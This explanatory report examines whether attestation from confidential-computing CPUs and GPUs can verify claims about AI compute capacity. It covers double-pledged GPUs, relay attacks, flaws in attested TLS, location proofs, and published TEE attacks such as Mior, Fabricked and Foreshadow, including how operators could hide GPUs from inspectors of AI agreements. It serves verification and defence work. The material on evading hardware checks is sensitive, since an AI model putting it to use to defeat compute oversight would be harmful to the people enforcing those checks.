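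Kate's claim that her cards are about 1.2 times as fast as an A100 has less support. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that it rests on a single benchmark, in which an unlocked card reached 85.9 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and an A100 reached 72.5. Both speeds are close to the A100's rating for its ordinary arithmetic units (78 TFLOP/s) and far below its rating for the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI training (312 TFLOP/s), so the benchmark probably didn't measure the matrix units.

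In Kate's tests, the computer still identified the altered CMP 170HX cards by the mining card's device number, which shows the danger of converting a list of model names into FLOP/s. The case doesn't involve a false attestation report, because the CMP 170HX predates NVIDIA's confidential mode. A similar change to an H100 would be more likely to affect its report, because the attestation measurements include fuses, but nobody would see the change if the owner never attested that GPU.

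More often, a GPU is slower than its specification suggests. NVIDIA lets operators configure the H100's power limit, which is up to 700 watts on the SXM version. In *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the capacity on a datasheet from what a customer can use, and list heat, faults and competing work among the reasons for the difference. They prove that no one can determine these losses from the specifications alone.

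The team, which is developing its own system for metering compute, compared its calibrated ratings for several chips with ratings projected from datasheets. The two differed by 10.5 per cent for NVIDIA's H200 and by 74.2 per cent for AMD's MI300X. Outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated ratings from the datasheets, so the comparison is clearer evidence that the choice of method matters than of which rating is right.

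### Connections between chips

How good the connections need to be depends on the job. Answering questions from many separate users may need little communication between servers, but training one large model across 1,024 GPUs requires them to exchange results constantly. With eight GPUs per server, the company's cluster would fill 128 servers. An SXM H100 can exchange data with other GPUs in its server at 900 gigabytes per second, but the attestation reports don't cover the network between servers.

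The mining cards show how a slow connection can limit the benefit of adding a second card. Each card's link to the rest of the computer carried only about 1 gigabyte per second. In the forum benchmark, one card running the language model Qwen2.5-72B processed a prompt of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text) at 1,092 tokens per second. When two cards shared the work within each layer of the model, which requires frequent exchanges of data, the speed fell to 420. Assigning different layers to each card reduced these exchanges, but the speed was 1,084, no better than with one card. The second card did help the model write its answer faster, raising the speed from 27.3 to 33.7 tokens per second when the cards shared each layer.

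The reports also don't show whether the GPUs are in one place. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's device identities and signed measurements contain no information about a machine's location. The 1,024 H100s could be spread across four cities and still produce a complete set of valid reports.

Even GPUs in the same data centre can be hard to use together. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 Alibaba study of GPUs in production, which found that high demand for GPUs doesn't guarantee high effective use. CPU bottlenecks and the layout of the connections can keep GPUs from being used. Some of the company's 1,024 GPUs might likewise be genuine, working and idle but still unusable for a customer's large job.

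### Pledging the same GPUs twice

A dishonest company could show the same 1,024 GPUs to one customer at nine o'clock and another at ten. Each customer would receive fresh, genuine reports with valid signatures and 1,024 different identifiers, and would expect 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the month. The company would have promised 1,474,560 GPU-hours, twice as many as the cluster can provide in that time. If it divided the time equally and utilisation stayed at 40 per cent, each customer would get about 5.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

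Douceur describes a related problem in networks where a newcomer needs existing members to vouch for it. If members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest machine can pass with one group, then reuse its resources to pass under a new name with the next. If a network has ten members and requires two of them to vouch for each newcomer, one machine could gain five identities.

Simultaneous tests prevent the same hardware from being counted more than once only if the tests can't share work. Douceur shows that a machine can combine several testers' puzzles into one and send everyone the same solution. This helps an honest machine answer many testers, and a tester can detect cheating by comparing the solutions from supposedly different machines. But two customers who never compare results could each accept the same cluster's work as proof that they had their own cluster.

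*LooPIN* (2024), which describes a protocol for a decentralised compute market, treats possession and commitment as separate problems and lists lack of commitment as an attack alongside false identities and outsourcing. Its verifiers choose servers at random and reject answers that arrive after a deadline. Random timing makes it riskier for a server to take on other work between tests but does not prevent it.

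The customers in the example could discover the fraud by comparing lists of device identifiers, but only if they knew about each other and received the same identifiers for the same GPUs. Anonymous reports would again prevent this. A register of every pledge would also expose the fraud, if the company had to use it.

Another method is to add up the company's commitments. Li and colleagues propose that a provider should never bill for more compute than its hardware could physically deliver. Their own site, with a capacity of 59.5 standard units, could deliver about 33,400 unit-hours over 720 hours at 78 per cent utilisation, and it billed 33,000. An auditor could use the same calculation to expose the company with 1,024 GPUs, but only if they could see both contracts.

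The promise to keep the GPUs available for 30 days is even harder to verify in advance. Daily reports would show that the GPUs were present each day, but the evidence would not be complete until the month was over. At the start, the customer can rely only on the company's incentives, such as a deposit the company loses if it fails to deliver.

### "At least" and "no more than"

The 1,024 device identifiers set a minimum for the number of GPUs, but not for their combined speed. The figure of 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is that minimum number multiplied by the maximum speed of each GPU. The cluster's real speed could be lower if the GPUs run below their peak, or higher if the company has more of them. To show that the company's GPUs reach at least a given combined speed, the verifier has to measure them while they are all working.

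Attestation alone can't show that a company has no more than 1,024 GPUs. If an agreement set that limit and the company kept another 1,024 switched off in a warehouse, the inspector would receive the same reports as from a company that obeyed the limit. Stronger signatures wouldn't help, because the hidden GPUs don't sign anything. Unlike a seller, who wants every GPU to respond, a company trying to evade a limit would choose which ones respond.

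*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates accounting for the use of known data centres from checking that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. For hidden facilities, it considers sources such as whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, none of which depend on the chips' owner cooperating.

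Device identities could still help enforce an upper limit if inspectors had a complete list of the GPUs NVIDIA had made and reliable records of who bought them. If the records showed that the company owned 2,048 H100s and only 1,024 responded, the inspectors would know which ones to ask about. The evidence of the missing GPUs would come from the sales records, which would list a secretly transferred GPU under the wrong owner.

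## Can one machine's report be passed off as another's?

An operator can pass off one machine's report as another's, often without breaking any key. In a relay attack, the operator answers the verifier's challenge with a genuine report from a different machine. Suppose the company that claims to have 1,024 H100s owns only 600 and rents the other 424 from a cloud provider. When the verifier sends a nonce for each GPU, the company forwards 424 of the nonces to the rented servers and returns the reports as if they came from its own data centre. Every signature and certificate is valid, and no two reports share a device identifier.

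The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the rented GPUs sign new reports. The company doesn't need the cloud provider's help, because a tenant's software can request a report with any nonce.

An operator can also relay only part of the evidence, for example by combining a CPU report from one machine with a GPU report from another. Or it can let an honest machine pass the check, then divert the verifier's encrypted connection to a different machine.

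Response times rarely expose a relay. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of optical fibre and back. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) measured about 50 milliseconds for a TDX attestation on Google Cloud and about 1,100 on a local server. Ordinary differences between installations can therefore hide the delay a relay adds.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

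A verifier often sends data or a test to the attested machine, so it needs to confirm that its connection ends at that machine. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally identifies a server by a long-term certificate. In attested TLS, the server presents attestation evidence alongside or instead of the usual certificate.

If the certificate is replaced, the client learns that a TEE is running the right software, but not whose server it is. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this problem in both Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed IETF protocol. An attacker can redirect the connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE, and can read what the client sends if they have compromised that server. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes the attacker as someone who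 controls the network and has access to the attestation key of any one machine.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if the connection ends at a machine that the attacker can physically tamper with. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to protect data, since any intact TEE running the right software will protect it. But diversion misleads someone counting machines even if both machines are intact.

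Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, then looked for relay attacks that would remain after a fix for diversion. They studied protocols that send the evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. They modelled these protocols in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks, and tested this condition:

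for all *e*, *x* and *y*: Client(*e*, *x*) and Server(*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

If a client accepts evidence *e* on a connection with key *x*, and the attested server produced *e* on a connection with key *y*, then *x* and *y* must be the same key. In a relay they differ, because the client shares one key with the attacker and the attacker shares another with the server.

The team tested the condition for three successive secrets in a TLS connection: the first secret the two sides share, the key that protects the client's last handshake message, and the key that protects the data the client sends afterwards. Binding the evidence to the third secret is the strongest form of the condition and implies the other two. The client needs this binding before it sends anything sensitive.

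The designs differ in what the server puts in the report's free-form field to tie the report to the connection, and the team tested seven options. Both sides compute one of the values used, the "early exporter", from the client's opening message.

| Value in the report | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's system, before an update |
| Client's attestation nonce | No product listed |
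| Early exporter | No product listed |
| Server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An IETF draft for attested TLS |

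None of the seven prevented relay attacks. When the report contains only the TLS nonce, the attacker passes the nonce to a genuine server and presents the resulting evidence on their own connection, without needing a secret key. Adding the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker must also obtain the matching private key. The attacker can obtain it if the software leaks it or if someone outside the TEE supplied it.

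Sardar and colleagues conclude that evidence sent during the handshake can be tied to the second secret at most. A later draft, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), urges developers to attest after the handshake, when both sides already have the key that protects their data.

The vulnerability record CVE-2026-33697 covers one of the affected products, Cocos AI, which runs AI workloads on AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, and to exploit it an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes code. There was no patch when the record appeared in March 2026.

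The Consortium archived its prototype in July, and in September the developer Privasys moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake. As of the September draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies Meta's system as Private Processing for WhatsApp.

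The record's severity score is 7.5 out of 10, and Sardar and colleagues cite it as a sign that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. Their comparison is uneven because it includes physical attacks such as TEE.fail, which have no score since chip makers exclude them from their threat models. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post by a confidential-computing vendor, accepts the finding but says that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, "not the hardware, and not remote attestation itself". The CVE record supports this distinction, since the attack it describes requires a key that the TEE is supposed to protect.

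An attacker may be able to obtain the temporary key more easily when the attacker is also the prover. A company making a capacity claim might write the software that runs inside the TEE, and could design it to hand over the key. To prevent this, the verifier has to choose or inspect the software, confirm that it generates the key inside the TEE and never exports it, and then check the software's measurement.

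*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require changes to the application or its TLS library. The mechanism attests that the server's one-time key material originated inside the protected virtual machine, and it blocks outgoing traffic until this check succeeds.

### Tying a GPU to a CPU

The CPU and GPU reports carry signatures from different companies' keys, and neither report has to identify the other chip. Using the same nonce in both doesn't prove that they came from the same machine. An operator with a confidential virtual machine but no GPU could therefore add a GPU report from someone else's server. TEE.fail demonstrates this with a borrowed GPU report.

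*Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security firm CENSUS, describes tests of TDX machines with H100s on an early-access Google Cloud service. The tests used two separate attestation services, Intel's and NVIDIA's.

On current systems, software inside the confidential virtual machine can link the GPU's report to the CPU's. It sets up an encrypted session with the GPU, checks the GPU's report, and confirms that the attested GPU is the one at the other end of the session. The CPU's report then gives the remote verifier evidence that the right software performed these checks. If an attacker can forge the CPU's measurement, this evidence is worthless, even if the GPU's keys are secure.

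Hardware device assignment ties the GPU more strongly to the CPU. The relevant standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), covers devices attached over PCI Express, the usual connection between a GPU and a CPU. TDX Connect is Intel's version for its confidential virtual machines. The virtual machine examines the GPU's identity and measurements before accepting it. The hardware encrypts the link and locks the GPU's security settings, and the GPU can then access the virtual machine's private memory directly. A remote verifier still needs the virtual machine's software to report which GPU it accepted.

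The H100 systems described so far use the older method, a shared "bounce buffer" for encrypted data. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes a new format for reporting results that supports both methods. This draft is the May version of the Azure format that Xia and Yu helped write. The GPU's result has a field for its mode, and the draft's sample result contains the label for the bounce buffer.

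The format supports composite attestation, in which a verifier combines evidence from several components into one result. An optional field records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" (true, false or unknown). The draft doesn't prescribe how the verifier should establish the binding, so how far a customer can rely on a value of "true" depends on the verifier's method.

Kostal and colleagues also assume that the machine's components don't change after setup. Adding a GPU later would require a new attestation, because the result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier collected the evidence. They further assume that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, but large training runs depend on those links.

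The draft's sample is only an illustration, but it also shows why someone estimating capacity should look beyond the overall verdict. The sample machine passes and all its components count as bound, but Intel's part of the result marks the platform as out of date. In the GPU's part, the verifier found no reference value for some measurements, including the fuses, which can determine how much of a GPU works.

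### Why a report doesn't show where a machine is

A chip's attestation keys work just as well in a garage as in a guarded data centre. The chip has no trusted way to determine its location, and the operator controls the network between the chip and the verifier. Satellite positioning would require extra hardware, which the operator could interfere with.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) connects this omission to the assumptions behind confidential computing. Chip makers exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models because they expect the machine to be in a trustworthy data centre, but the attestation report contains no evidence that it is. The paper uses the term "proof of cloud" for cryptographic evidence that the hardware belongs to a known provider's data centre.

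Rezabek and colleagues developed one such method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores hashes of the software a server starts, and signs those hashes on request. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's permanent key, in effect stating that the TPM is in one of its data centres. On existing cloud platforms, these certificates often name the region and zone. The verifier must then establish that the TPM and the TEE are in the same server.

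In the simpler version of DCEA, the provider runs the host software and gives the confidential virtual machine a virtual TPM. Both the virtual TPM and Intel's TDX hardware record hashes of the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and start-up settings. The verifier can compare the two records to detect a TPM record taken from a virtual machine that started different software. But the provider controls the virtual TPM and its certificate, so the verifier has to trust the provider to link them honestly.

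The stronger version is for customers who rent a whole server and install their own host software, which the verifier doesn't trust. When the server starts, an Intel feature measures the firmware, the hypervisor and the virtual TPM program and stores the results in the physical TPM. The virtual TPM then creates a signing key that works only while those measurements have approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key, and the confidential virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its TDX report.

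These signatures connect the evidence from the two chips. If the operator modifies the hypervisor, the virtual TPM can no longer use its signing key. If the operator substitutes a TPM record signed with another server's key, that key won't match the hash in the TDX report. These checks are meant to prevent what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack, in which an operator runs the virtual machine on its own premises and forwards every request for TPM evidence to a server in the cloud.

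Two servers with identical software produce identical software measurements, so the measurements can't identify a particular server. Rezabek and colleagues instead identify it by the TPM's certificate and a unique identifier in the TDX report. If an operator has two identically configured servers, this defence works only if the approved software on the cloud server also refuses to provide TPM evidence to a virtual machine elsewhere. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach mention time limits on simultaneous challenges as a further defence, since a long relay adds delay.

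The main theorem compares DCEA with an imaginary TEE that can truthfully report that it is in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the host software can do no more against DCEA than against the imaginary TEE. The proof assumes that the CPU and TPM are genuine, have no unknown hardware flaws, and weren't tampered with before or after delivery, and that the provider issues correct certificates. It therefore rules out certain software attacks on the location evidence, but doesn't show that the provider's building is secure.

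Rezabek and colleagues estimate that the extra checks take about 0.6 seconds in total. This is roughly the sum of their measurements for a virtual TPM record (0.3 seconds), a TDX attestation on Google Cloud (0.05) and a comparison of the results (0.2). With their figures for a physical TPM (0.55) and TDX on their local server (1.1), the total would be about 1.9 seconds. Either delay is acceptable for a check at the start of a session.

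Availability is a bigger limitation. In the team's survey of five providers, only Google Cloud fully supported both versions of DCEA on TDX. Azure supported only the version with a virtual TPM, and Amazon didn't offer TDX. AMD's processors lack the run-time registers that the comparison needs.

DCEA also requires the verifier to trust the data centre, which Rezabek and colleagues describe as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They argue that a provider would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by tampering with a server. This argument is plausible when a small company rents machines from a large cloud provider, but much weaker when the provider itself makes the capacity claim or when a government can pressure the provider.

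### Lists of known machines

A simpler approach is to check each report against a list of approved chip identifiers. In Sakurai's version, an organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of every processor it manages. The verifier then compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the certificate. On Intel's TDX, this added about 5 milliseconds to verification.

The list prevents an attacker from presenting a processor at home as one of the organisation's. According to Sakurai, this holds even if the attacker has extracted the home processor's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor's identifier. But an operator can forward a challenge to a processor on the list. The report will match, so the verifier must also confirm that its connection ends at that processor.

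Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way, but only for Intel's TEEs. The owner signs a statement containing the platform's identifier, and the verifier looks for the same identifier in the attestation evidence. This is easier to deploy than DCEA but doesn't check the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues suggest using both, with the endorsement establishing who owns the machine and DCEA establishing what host software it runs.

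AMD has a more limited option for cloud providers. They can sign reports with keys that identify the provider but not the individual chip, so a customer can tell which company's machine produced the report. Sakurai doubts that AMD's documentation allows other kinds of organisation to use these keys.

Every list depends on someone keeping it accurate. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach give the example of a data-centre operator who removes an approved machine from the building. Until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory, the machine can produce valid evidence from its new location. Participants in the IETF's discussions have also asked how a verifier would obtain the legitimate identifiers.

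The Proof of Cloud Alliance addresses part of this problem with a shared registry that links chips to physical locations. Its members verify a machine by methods such as visiting it or attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai, whose own design competes with the registry, considers this process costly, but a visit provides evidence about location that an owner's signature can't provide.

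DCEA and these lists all start from the CPU. None of them directly shows where a GPU is, so a verifier interested in AI computing power still has to find out which GPUs are connected to each approved CPU.

### What a relay changes about a capacity claim

The company's 424 rented GPUs may be as good as its own for a customer who only needs the work done. If the company can use them for the full 30 days, "this compute can be reached" is true, even though "this party owns it here" is false. The customer depends on the rental contract as well as the hardware. If the company rented the GPUs for only an hour around the check, it would have 600 left when the work began. The cloud provider might also have promised the same GPUs to someone else.

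A relay is more serious if the claim is about ownership or location. Suppose an international agreement requires the company to keep 1,024 specific H100s in a declared building, and inspectors have all the device identifiers. The company could move 424 of the GPUs to a secret site and forward the inspectors' challenges there. The inspectors would still receive fresh reports from every GPU on their list, while the company used 424 of them in a building nobody was monitoring.

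Inspectors would also need evidence that the GPUs were in the declared building. DCEA usually relies on an independent cloud provider to vouch for this, but here the company owns the building and there is no such provider. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could instead certify privately owned hardware using attestation, tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. Someone independent of the company would still have to install and inspect the enclosures.

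## Which side channels and software flaws weaken the evidence?

Attacks on TEEs differ in how much they undermine a capacity claim. The mildest attacks leak a tenant's data without weakening the evidence of capacity. For example, if the company with 1,024 H100s read a customer's disk-encryption key out of a confidential virtual machine, it would defeat the main purpose of confidential computing, but its chips would still be genuine and their reports accurate.

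A forged measurement does more damage. A genuine chip signs the report, but the measurement in it doesn't match the running software, because the operator either substituted the measurement or altered the software after launch. The verifier can then no longer rely on anything it learned from that software, such as whether a GPU is attached to this server. The GPUs still sign their own reports with their own keys, so the verifier could count 1,024 GPUs without knowing which machines they are in.

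Someone who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign any report without using the chip, so reports signed with that key are no longer reliable evidence. If the key's certificate names one chip, a verifier who compares identifiers will count that chip only once, however many false reports arrive, but if the identifiers are hidden, an attacker can use one stolen key to fake a whole cluster.

### Traces in shared hardware

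A side channel is an indirect source of information about a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Programs on the same processor share caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. Data loads faster from a cache than from main memory, so an attacker who times their own memory accesses can work out which addresses another program has used.

Confidential virtual machines don't hide these traces from the operator. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay*, about a research paper of the same name, describes how researchers tracked the memory accesses of Intel TDX machines down to single cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache stores data. AMD considers such techniques outside its threat model and advises developers to write programs whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

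Encrypted memory can leak information too. SEV-SNP's encryption is deterministic, so an observer can learn about the data by watching the ciphertext change, as Wilke demonstrated in a dissertation. Intel's SGX and TDX stop software from reading the ciphertext. AMD added a similar option, ciphertext hiding, to its Zen 5 processors, according to AMD's *SNPeek*.

Transient-execution attacks recover the data itself. To save time, a processor starts executing instructions before determining whether they should run. If its prediction was wrong or the program lacked permission, it discards the results. But the cache can still hold a trace of the protected data, which lets an attacker recover the data by timing memory accesses.

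Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues disclosed in August 2018, used this method against Intel's SGX to read enclave data from the cache closest to the processor core. The team extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave, which let them sign reports for enclaves that didn't exist. The key was part of Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID scheme, and in that scheme's fully anonymous mode it could be used to impersonate any number of machines. Intel responded with processor updates that clear the cache when an enclave stops running, and issued new keys to updated machines.

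SKYFALL, a 2026 attack on AMD's processors, also reads protected data from the cache but has not been used to recover an attestation key. The cache uses a short hash of each address to predict where the data is stored, and different addresses can share a hash. *SKYFALL* found that addresses the processor uses internally can collide in this way with addresses that ordinary software can choose. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can exploit a collision to sample data they have no right to read.

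According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a team from ETH Zurich and Google deliberately made a virtual machine fail as it started. The processor had already cached part of the machine's saved state and didn't clear it. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key, but to get the key they had modified the virtual machine to pause at the right moment. They expect a real attacker could instead step through the virtual machine until the key appeared. SKYFALL also exposed decrypted processor updates and memory reserved for the computer's firmware.

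The results probably differ largely because the two companies' chips sign their reports in different places. Intel's quoting enclave runs on the main processor cores, whose caches Foreshadow could read, while AMD's security processor is a separate core with its own internal memory. Intel's choice still matters because TDX machines built to the 2025 specification rely on an SGX enclave for signing. However, Cimpanu (2026), in *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*, reported in October that Intel was discontinuing SGX.

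A data leak can still help a dishonest prover indirectly. If the leaked data includes the temporary key of an encrypted connection, the operator may be able to relay a report from the machine that leaked it, as in the attacks on attested TLS. An operator who recognises a verifier's test by its memory accesses could also give the virtual machine more resources until the test ends.

### Attacks on AMD's internal routing

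A modern server processor consists of several small chips joined by an internal network, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric. The network carries data between the processor cores, main memory, attached devices and the security processor. The security processor enforces SEV-SNP partly by writing to main memory, including to the table that records which virtual machine owns each memory page. If the network sends those writes elsewhere, the protection fails even though the security processor worked correctly.

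Software that the customer doesn't trust configures part of this network. The motherboard maker knows its board's layout, so AMD lets the board's start-up firmware set many of the routes and has the security processor check them. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) reports a gap in these checks. The firmware can't change the routes to main memory, but it can change the routes to attached devices, which take priority.

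In their attack, the security processor's writes to the ownership table never arrive, so the table doesn't stop the hypervisor from reaching protected memory. The team forged attestation reports and turned on debugging while a victim's virtual machine was running. An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, but not physical access. AMD says the flaw affects "some Zen 5-based products", from its newest server generation, but its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors.

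The attack in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) requires control of only the hypervisor. It tricks the security processor, which has privileges the hypervisor lacks, into changing the chip's configuration. The researchers forged attestation reports and enabled debugging in every attempt on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.

BreakFAST demonstrates forged measurements, but the flaw may allow more than that. AMD (2026) warns that it could let an attacker run their own code on the security processor, and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. Since the security processor signs the attestation reports, such an attacker might be able to extract its attestation key. Giersfeld and colleagues don't report having done so.

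*Staleus*, another attack from the same group, changes a setting instead of the routes, making the security processor ignore recent data in the main processor's caches (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026). The security processor then works from out-of-date values, and the hypervisor can overwrite what the security processor records. The researchers used this to alter the protected record of a virtual machine's measurement and policy, and then to read and change the machine's memory after it had passed attestation.

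AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* stresses that the attack depends on precise timing, while Schlüter and Shinde report a 100 per cent success rate on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips. Both can be right, because a malicious hypervisor controls much of the timing.

### Mior

*Mior* (2026), a software-only attack that became public in November, redirects the security processor's writes to a device the attacker controls, whereas in Fabricked those writes are lost. The ETH Zurich team used a graphics card, which could return the values it received, because the team believes the security processor reads them back to check them. Start-up therefore finished without errors, but part of the real ownership table stayed blank. The blank part included the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could rewrite the protections.

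The team first used this to enable debugging on a confidential virtual machine that had it disabled. They could then read and change the machine's memory through the security processor's debugging commands. According to The Hacker News, this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, whose reports then described the harmless software.

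The copied measurement is the bigger problem for a capacity claim. Suppose a verifier approves a program that checks and reports which GPUs are attached to a server. With Mior, the company could run a modified program that falsely reports eight GPUs, and the chip would sign a fresh report with the verifier's nonce and the approved program's measurement. If the verifier also demands a signed report from each GPU, the company needs eight genuine GPUs, but it could relay their reports from elsewhere.

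The Mior attack requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, plus an attached device such as a graphics card. An outsider would find these hard to obtain. Even a flaw like PwnEscape, which Cimpanu describes as letting a tenant break out of a virtual machine on Linux's KVM hypervisor, wouldn't by itself provide modified start-up firmware. But the operator of a GPU server already has all three. AMD tells customers not to trust the hypervisor or the start-up firmware, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this attack.

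The team tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but it couldn't modify their start-up firmware. Ciphertext hiding didn't prevent either attack. AMD lists new SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the full platform firmware in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow.

These findings don't show that Intel's processors are safer, because Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first but gave up because its checks on the internal network are proprietary and undocumented. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD had disclosed. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers with physical access can also forge TDX reports, using a device on the memory bus.

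### Memory faults on GPUs

Less is public about flaws in GPU attestation. Gu and colleagues observed that the H100 leaks data, for example through unencrypted queue information and transfer times, but these leaks don't affect the GPU's signed identity. GPUThor, a different kind of attack, changes the contents of a GPU's memory.

GPUThor is a form of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes tests by University of Toronto researchers on four models of NVIDIA workstation card. With error correction off, the researchers flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte.

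NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the defence against an earlier attack by the same team. The cards' error correction can repair one flipped bit in a protected block and detect two, but if three flip, it can "correct" the block to the wrong value. With error correction on, a day of hammering one bank of an RTX A6000's memory caused 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. The researchers also used the attack to gain full administrative control of the host computer.

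That result doesn't transfer directly to an attested H100. The workstation cards predate NVIDIA's confidential mode and use GDDR6 memory, and the researchers matched their access pattern to those chips' refresh schedule. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory stacked inside the GPU's package. GPUThor also requires the attacker to run a program on the target GPU. In confidential mode, the GPU belongs to a confidential virtual machine, and an operator outside that machine can't ordinarily submit work to it.

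The operator of a confidential server also has less to gain from hammering than an attacker on a workstation. On a workstation, control of the host exposes other users' data, so GPUThor belongs with the data leaks. The server's operator already controls the host, and flipping bits in a workload's data doesn't produce an attestation key. High-bandwidth memory may still be vulnerable to hammering. The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory, so encryption wouldn't scramble the effect of a successful bit flip.

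The attack can reduce capacity even without altering an attestation report. On the tested A6000, an error that was detected but could not be corrected occurred about once every two hours, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. A hostile tenant on a shared card could therefore take away computing time that the card's owner had promised to someone else.

### Patches and version numbers

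AMD has released new firmware in response to the attacks on its processors, and most of its bulletins list the firmware versions that a verifier should require. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes the stack-pointer flaw in the table. The hypervisor could change a hidden setting to corrupt the register that holds the location of a program's temporary data.

| Attack | Grade | Access needed | Chips | Fix |
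|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Key extraction | Software on the same machine | Intel chips with SGX | 2018 |
| SKYFALL | Data leak | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| Stack-pointer flaw | Forged measurement (altered after launch) | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Microcode in July 2025 |
| Fabricked | Forged measurement | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Zen 5, with fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | November and December 2025 |
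| BreakFAST | Forged measurement | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Forged measurement | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Forged measurement | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and an attached device | Zen 5 | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |

The dates for AMD's platform firmware show when server makers received it. Their customers had to wait for the server maker's own update.

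Version numbers are useful because an operator can't easily inflate them, and copying a harmless program's measurement into a malicious virtual machine doesn't change them. For Fabricked, AMD advises verifiers to require SEV-SNP firmware version 28 or higher on the EPYC 9004 series, and version 5 or higher on the 9005 series. For BreakFAST, verifiers need to check a different component, such as the security processor's bootloader on the 9004 series.

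But the protection depends on the verifier refusing older versions. A verifier that checks only the signature and the measurement will accept a forged report from a machine with version 27, because both are valid. Patching honest machines doesn't prevent this, since a dishonest operator can leave their own unpatched.

A verifier can't always tell from the version numbers in an attestation report whether a fix is present. AMD's bulletin on Staleus names the firmware packages that contain the fix but doesn't say which version number to look for in a report. The same packages fix Fabricked, so a verifier could use the Fabricked threshold instead. However, the packages also include start-up firmware, which the operator can replace. If any part of the Staleus fix is in that firmware, the version numbers won't show when it is missing.

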